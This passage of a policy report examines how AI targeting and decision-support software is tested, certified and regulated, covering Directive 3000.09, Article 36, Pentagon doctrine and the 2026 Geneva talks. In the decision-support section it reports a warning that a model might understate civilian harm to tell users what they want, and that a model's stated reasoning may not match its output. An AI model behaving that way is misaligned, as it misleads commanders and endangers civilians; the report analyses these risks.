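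The program trained on the Palisades contained 98 per cent of the fires there but only 6 per cent in the Pyrenees, about as many as random tactics. On Salamis it scored below both baselines. The program trained on the Pyrenees performed much better elsewhere, perhaps because fires in the Palisades were so easy to contain that good tactics made little difference. Its performance did drop slightly in the Palisades. Çetinkaya and colleagues call that gap statistically insignificant at one point, but their own test gives p = 0.0012, so the gap is probably real.

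Smaller changes also lowered scores. A program trained on Pyrenees fires that all started at one point scored 0.93 when fires started there, but −0.07 when they started elsewhere in the same four square kilometres. In the Palisades, hotter, drier and windier weather cut the best program's score from 0.97 to 0.38. A reviewer who repeated only the training conditions would have missed both problems.

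These figures don't predict how a weapon network would perform. The simulation assumed perfect information and aircraft that always obeyed. Each program seems to have come from a single training run, and another run might have produced a different ranking. The programs received a code identifying the scenario, and those trained in one place had seen only one code, which may explain part of the drop in performance. The fleet never changed, so the study shows only the effect new conditions can have, and a change in composition could add to that effect.

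The scoring formula would need its own review. It divides deaths by the local population and burnt area by the size of the region, so the direct penalty for one burnt hectare equals the penalty for 33 deaths in the Palisades and about one death in the Pyrenees. Çetinkaya and colleagues call the measure notional, but testers who looked only at average scores could easily overlook a similar quirk in a targeting program.

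### What a reviewer can certify

How much a reviewer can certify depends on what may change after the review. If the architecture is fixed after the design stage, she can certify its units, links and software versions for the conditions in which testers tried them together. The tests are the same whether people or an evolutionary algorithm found the design. Combat will still damage the network, but testers can prepare for the most likely losses. The earlier toy network of nine units has 46 configurations with at most two units missing, a manageable number.

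If software may reassemble the network during operations, the reviewer has to certify the limits on what the software may build and the mechanism that enforces them. Some limits are easy to verify. Suppose the rule is that every path from a sensor to a weapon must pass through an officer. One check with all 30 optional links switched on is enough, because removing a link cannot create a new path. If that configuration satisfies the rule, so do the other configurations, of which there are about a billion.

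Adding or removing a link can raise the error rate. Removing one might take away the second camera that exposed mistakes, and adding one might produce the false agreement between the two drones. So although the reviewer can prove that every proposal will reach an officer, she can only estimate from a sample how many will be wrong.

If the network goes on learning in the field, the version that selects targets may never have been tested. A reviewer can certify the version that left the laboratory and any fixed limits that learning cannot alter, but not how later versions will behave within those limits. More training doesn't always help. One firefighting program trained on 75,000 Palisades fires and then on 75,000 Pyrenees fires. It scored 0.941 in the Palisades, about the same as the program that had never trained there. Çetinkaya and colleagues think it may have lost some of what it learned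 from the Palisades fires. A targeting model that adapted to a desert campaign might likewise get worse at telling launchers from lorries in a city.

Refusing all updates would also be unsafe. Maven's vision model was trained on images of Afghanistan, and ARI reports that it was not useful for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine in 2022 until it was retrained on images from there. An armed force can collect data in the field, retrain the model elsewhere and release each version only after tests, but it must decide how much of the original review to repeat each time.

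### Article 36 and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. Lawyers reviewing a missile might ask whether it is accurate enough to hit a military target without hitting the houses around it. For a targeting network, they would need the error rates of the configuration that soldiers will use.

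The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires legal reviews when the department acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would cover faults that appear only when parts work together. After the initial operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also identify any new "operating states", each of which needs further tests.

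The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. A list of 30 links, each on or off, fits that definition, so taken literally, the directive would require about a billion sets of tests, one for each combination. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how to apply this requirement and would presumably group similar configurations, but the directive does not give a method for grouping them.

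### New links and retrained models

A new link that removes the operator's approval turns a semi-autonomous system into an autonomous one. Senior officials must then approve the system before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls under an exemption, such as the one for supervised defence of bases against missile attacks. If the operator's approval is still required, the change needs no senior review, but the rules on testing and on legal review of modifications still apply.

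An autonomous weapon that has already passed a senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The list does not include links, but connecting a launcher-hunting network to a sensor that detects people would probably change the network's targets. The link between the two drones would not change the targets, although it made false nominations 20 times as common.

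Retraining does affect the algorithm, but the directive does not define "substantially", and an accuracy figure can hide the difference. Suppose a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 test images before retraining and 50 afterwards, but only 10 of these are the same images. Its accuracy is still 95 per cent, yet it now mislabels 40 images that it used to get right. If most of those show buses, the lawyers should know. (These rules may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, but no new edition seems to be public.)

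The Pentagon is trying to reduce repeat reviews of counter-drone equipment. Under a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026, the services may not redo a safety review of equipment already reviewed in the same set-up and for the same purpose, unless "a material change creates a new risk". The quotation is from the Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must use clearances that other services have already given to a component or configuration. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version followed in November, so details may differ from those given here.

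Repeating identical tests makes little sense while drones threaten a base. But when a new link is added, someone has to judge whether it creates a new risk before any test has been run on it. Clearing one component also provides little evidence of how it will behave when combined with others.

### Reviews of decision support software

Software that its owner calls decision support may avoid weapon reviews altogether. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it presumably does not cover a program that only sorts intelligence reports. But the same program could count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system if it were used to cue targets for a gun. Hegseth's memo exempts non-weapon counter-drone equipment, such as passive sensors, from extensive review, even though a false detection by such a sensor could send an interceptor towards a light aircraft.

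Article 36 leaves a similar gap. Blanchard and Bruun write that autonomous weapons clearly need a review, but that it is less clear whether decision-support software does. They report the Red Cross's view that such software is a means of warfare if integrated into a weapon platform, and a method of warfare if it influences how weapons are used. On that view, Maven would need a review. States have not addressed the question systematically.

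This software goes through ordinary checks. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 covers software across the department and makes operational evaluation part of the automated delivery of updates, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These checks can catch bugs and security holes, but a ranking formula could pass them all and still favour attacks that a lawyer would reject.

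ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard document listing an AI system's training data, known failures and suitable uses. The document would help anyone later reviewing a network that contains the system, but a supplier cannot list the failures of combinations that do not exist yet.

### Limiting the permitted configurations

An armed force could let its software choose only among configurations that testers have approved. The firefighting results give some support for this. In the Palisades, the program trained there contained 98 per cent of fires and the fixed rule 87 per cent, but on Salamis the fixed rule did better than that program. So it seems sensible to let software adapt where testers have checked it and to use something simpler elsewhere. The program trained in both places beat the fixed rule even on Salamis, so broader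 training can extend the range of places where software performs well, but confirming this required a test on Salamis.

Limiting commanders to approved paths will sometimes leave working equipment idle. Suppose testers have approved only the 12 paths through one command post in the toy network, and a missile destroys that post. The commander has no permitted path left, although 12 others still work. She can let the launcher escape or use an untested path, and under fire many commanders would use the untested one. An enemy who knew the list of approved paths would also know which post to hit.

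The rules could allow for this by setting stricter conditions for untested configurations instead of banning them. For example, the software might propose a path through the other command post, but an officer would have to confirm the target from an independent source and approve the shot herself. This would take longer, and some launchers would get away. Staff could record each use of an untested configuration so that testers can try it next and add it to the list if it works.

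## Law and policy on decision support and autonomous weapons

In the United States, the same targeting software can go through several kinds of weapon review or none, depending on how the Pentagon classifies it. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets different requirements for each category.

| Duty under the directive | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Decision support with no link to a weapon |
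| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design that allows appropriate human judgement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realistic testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval by senior officials before development and fielding | Yes, unless exempt | No | No |

Decision support software still has to pass ordinary software checks, and the law of war governs any attack that follows from its output.

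Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Bloomberg describes as far short of the meaningful human control that campaigners want. The requirement is vague and sets no minimum time or evidence for each target. An officer who approves each vehicle and a commander who approves an area for six hours could both meet it in the right circumstances.

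Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive neglects software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have given such software little attention because they assume it preserves human judgement, although it shapes the options people see. Their claim that the directive does not cover such software is slightly too broad, because the directive addresses software that cues targets for a gun. But it probably does not cover a program that gives a list of targets to an analyst who types them into another system, even if the analyst checks none of them.

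Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in which a target is about to move, and an analyst asks the software for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the extra harm against the risk that the target escapes. Decision support is working as intended here, but the commander and lawyer have no time to recalculate the estimate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model might understate the harm because it has learned to give users answers they want to hear. Researchers have seen this kind of failure in experiments with advanced models, but the experiments do not show how often it would happen in a headquarters.

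The two want the directive to require a named person who is accountable for each engagement, a careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, readable records of the model's reasoning, and a legal review of the software. A rough calculation suggests that staffing the human review is feasible. At the Iran war's average of 342 targets a day, spending five minutes on each target at each of six stages would take 171 hours of work a day, or about 17 people working ten-hour shifts. If the software proposed twice as many targets as the forces struck, the review would need about 34 people.

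Records of reasoning are less dependable, since a model's explanation need not match its output, as the example from the interceptor experiment suggests.

In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime. Like other rules limited to AI, the framework might not cover systems that rank weapons by a fixed formula.

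### The revised American doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, which has a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

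The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions describes the present, so it does not strictly contradict the chapter. But the phrase "initiates actions" covers both starting an attack and sending a drone for a closer look. If AI starts an attack and a person only monitors it, the directive would treat the system as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the AI only sends the drone, the network could remain semi-autonomous.

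Bloomberg calls the document the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. That seems a little strong, given the document's many cautions. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix describes earlier automation as no replacement for human thinking. The document also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but provides none.

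Doctrine cannot waive the directive, so a change to the directive would have more immediate effects. For example, a new exemption from senior review could let a service field a supervised weapon without approval from the department's top officials. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the directive, a period that ended no later than September. Outsiders may not learn of such changes quickly. The latest public edition of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018, although the Pentagon has revised it at least twice since and the current text is unclassified.

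### Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language models for fully autonomous weapons, as Villar recounts in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*. The dispute, which shows how much can depend on the word "fully", led the Pentagon to order Claude removed from its suppliers' military products.

According to Bloomberg, Anthropic held that its technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. These two principles can give different results for the program that fires after ten seconds unless an officer presses "stop". The Pentagon could argue that the program is not fully autonomous because a person can intervene, but it fails the second principle because the attack goes ahead without anyone deciding to fire.

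Neither principle rules out flagging potential targets in Maven for people to consider, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran war. The limit therefore concerned something the Pentagon says it does not use its AI for. The department may have wanted to keep that option open, or it may have objected to any supplier setting conditions on military operations.

Such a limit is also hard for a supplier to enforce. Anthropic could see at most the model's inputs and outputs, and on a classified network it might not see even those. It also could not tell from an output such as "vehicle 7, munition 3" whether an officer reviews it. A ban on a function, such as ranking people as targets, would be easier to check from inputs and outputs, but it would also forbid cases in which an officer examines each proposal carefully.

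Villar objects that a limit of this kind treats human authorisation as the main safeguard. She distinguishes software that displays information, which a person uses to work out what may be attacked, from software that generates the targets itself. A civilian who takes part in hostilities, for example, loses protection only while doing so. An officer judging whether a civilian has lost protection needs to know what the person is doing and in what circumstances, which a profile built from correlations in phone data may not show.

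This argument is good for people whose status depends on their behaviour, but weaker for a rocket launcher, which is a military objective wherever it stands. Villar also goes too far in suggesting that a machine-generated target prevents the officer from understanding the context. The officer could see the proposal together with the video and intelligence behind it, if the designers include them and she has time to look.

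### Verifying a target that software recommends

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and picking out the particular object (individuation). In the launcher case, people and machines might perform these tasks as follows.

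| Task | An officer approves each target | A munition searches an area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather information | Drone and recognition software | Intelligence staff before launch, the munition's sensors afterwards |
| Assess reliability | An analyst checks the image and label | People set a confidence threshold in advance, and the munition applies it |
| Characterise legally | Staff and the officer | Staff, for launchers as a class |
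| Individuate | The analyst or officer | The munition |

Sari argues that the duty to verify targets concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating an autonomous weapon. By his account, the Red Cross instead holds that the operator must complete verification before launch, and it rejects delegating any legal assessment to a machine.

Suppose a commander activates a munition at noon to search 100 square kilometres for launchers, and at 13.15 it finds a vehicle. Nobody could have verified the vehicle at noon because nobody knew it was there. On the Red Cross view, the attack is hard to justify unless the commander had limited the area and time so tightly that she already knew what the munition would find. Sari holds that verification continues after launch and that the munition can do part of it.

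Sari acknowledges an awkward consequence of his view, which is that a commander who has not finished verifying a target cannot finish weighing the civilian harm either. The proportionality rule applies to attacks on military objectives, so verification has to come first. A munition that is good at recognising launchers may be unable to detect a bus parked behind one. Even if the law lets a machine identify the launcher, someone still has to account for the potential harm to civilians on the bus.

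The timing is simpler with decision support, because the officer must verify the target before ordering the attack. How far she may rely on the software is less clear. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people use automated tools to inform their judgements, within limits.

Suppose the software gives a 90 per cent probability that the vehicle is a launcher. The treaty does not set a probability that is enough to justify an attack. If a second drone could check the vehicle within two minutes and the vehicle is not about to leave, that check is feasible and the officer should make it. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, waiting two minutes may not be feasible, and the same 90 per cent might be enough.

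Better software could therefore raise the legal standard. Bloomberg reports that several targeting experts hope software will automatically check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps. A headquarters that can run such a check in seconds would struggle to call it infeasible. At Minab, a warning that public sources showed a school at the site would have given the staff a reason to recheck the target.

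Using the reported Israeli systems as their case study, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They reject the assumption that such software is harmless because it only assists people, and they want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

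The Israeli military disputes some of the reporting that case study draws on, so it is uncertain how much human involvement shrank in practice. But the people who plan or decide on an attack have the duty to verify its target, whatever software they use. An officer who could have asked for the evidence behind a conclusion, but accepted it without seeing any, has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

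After an attack, it may be hard to establish who should have verified the target. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem" with autonomous weapons, whose behaviour reflects decisions by many people from design to use, and they expect similar difficulties with decision support. An analyst might confirm the label, a planner choose the weapon and a commander approve the attack, each assuming that another had verified the target. Naming one accountable person would help only if that person could see the evidence the others used.

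### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW is the main forum where states could agree on international rules, but its parties are still far from a treaty. Their Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November with a mandate for two more years of work. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the Guardian's report that the mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

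Under the previous mandate, quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument". Drafting the instrument itself goes further. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties have thus agreed to work on a text without committing themselves to negotiate a treaty.

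Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. A coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), the Ireland-led plan provided for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, both in 2027.

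About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, Khaama Press reports, citing Reuters. The Red Cross notes that 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October. But that resolution called for negotiating "an instrument", and a state can vote for negotiations without being ready to sign a treaty.

The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). It largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war. This lets states act without waiting for agreement, as the Pentagon did with its directive. But a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite its policy within 90 days, so the policy gives other states little assurance.

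Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the Guardian attributes the failure of the negotiating mandate to Russian objections. Israel also opposed the treaty plan. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had already described the American and Russian resistance in September.

The Red Cross said that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Engineers might meet the objection to unpredictability by building more predictable weapons. Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Hinds also objects on moral grounds to letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions, and told Alabama Public Radio that better technology cannot fix this.

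Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. The title of her speech (ICRC, 2026) extends the demand for human control to every "weapon, technology or method of war", which is broad enough to include decision support software.

Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). If each party independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28 per cent. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty could set stricter rules, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

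### Three options for decision support

The new instrument will probably leave out most decision support, because the characterisation the expert group adopted in September excludes systems when people determine the specific target. In 2025, before the mandate existed, Blanchard and Bruun compared three ways of dealing with such software.

States could include decision support systems in the talks on autonomous weapons. Both kinds of system raise questions about human involvement and danger to civilians, and the delegates have spent a decade learning how people work with automated targeting. Using the existing talks would also save the cost of a new forum.

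One objection is that these talks have mostly avoided distinguishing between technologies, so delegates might overlook problems specific to AI, such as the data used to train it, and lessons from the regulation of AI in medicine and policing. The range of software is another difficulty. Covering only programs that closely resemble autonomous weapons would leave out much of the targeting cycle, while covering everything from supply planning to target nomination could make the discussion too superficial to be useful. The November outcome adds a practical problem, since states that resisted binding rules on weapons are unlikely to welcome a wider subject.

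A second option is a separate process, for example in the General Assembly or at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Delegates could examine training data, surveillance and human rights, which the weapons talks have largely neglected. They might also avoid some of the arguments over framing that have slowed those talks. But they would first have to agree on what to discuss, which takes time and expertise.

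Two processes could also produce conflicting rules for the same equipment. Changing a single setting could move the launcher-hunting network from decision support to autonomy. Suppose the rules on decision support required a log of every recommendation, while the rules on autonomous weapons required only a log of attacks. If a force changed the setting at midday, it would have to keep two kinds of record for the same software that day, and an investigator might have no record of the afternoon's recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun therefore want any separate processes to exchange expertise and align their results.

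The third option is to rely on general principles for military AI, without a specific approach. This is flexible, which suits software that both logistics and targeting staff use. But the principles would probably stay at a high level. For example, a rule that people must exercise judgement would leave a headquarters unsure whether an officer may approve a list with one entry after 20 seconds.

Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three options, and that the choice will depend on political appetite. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process and draw on lessons from the autonomous weapons talks. One version they mention is a working group on decision support under the CCW's expert group. Decision support would have its own agenda, but the same experienced delegates would handle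 both subjects and could catch conflicting rules early. However, the convention's parties would have to create the group by consensus, so a single state could block it.
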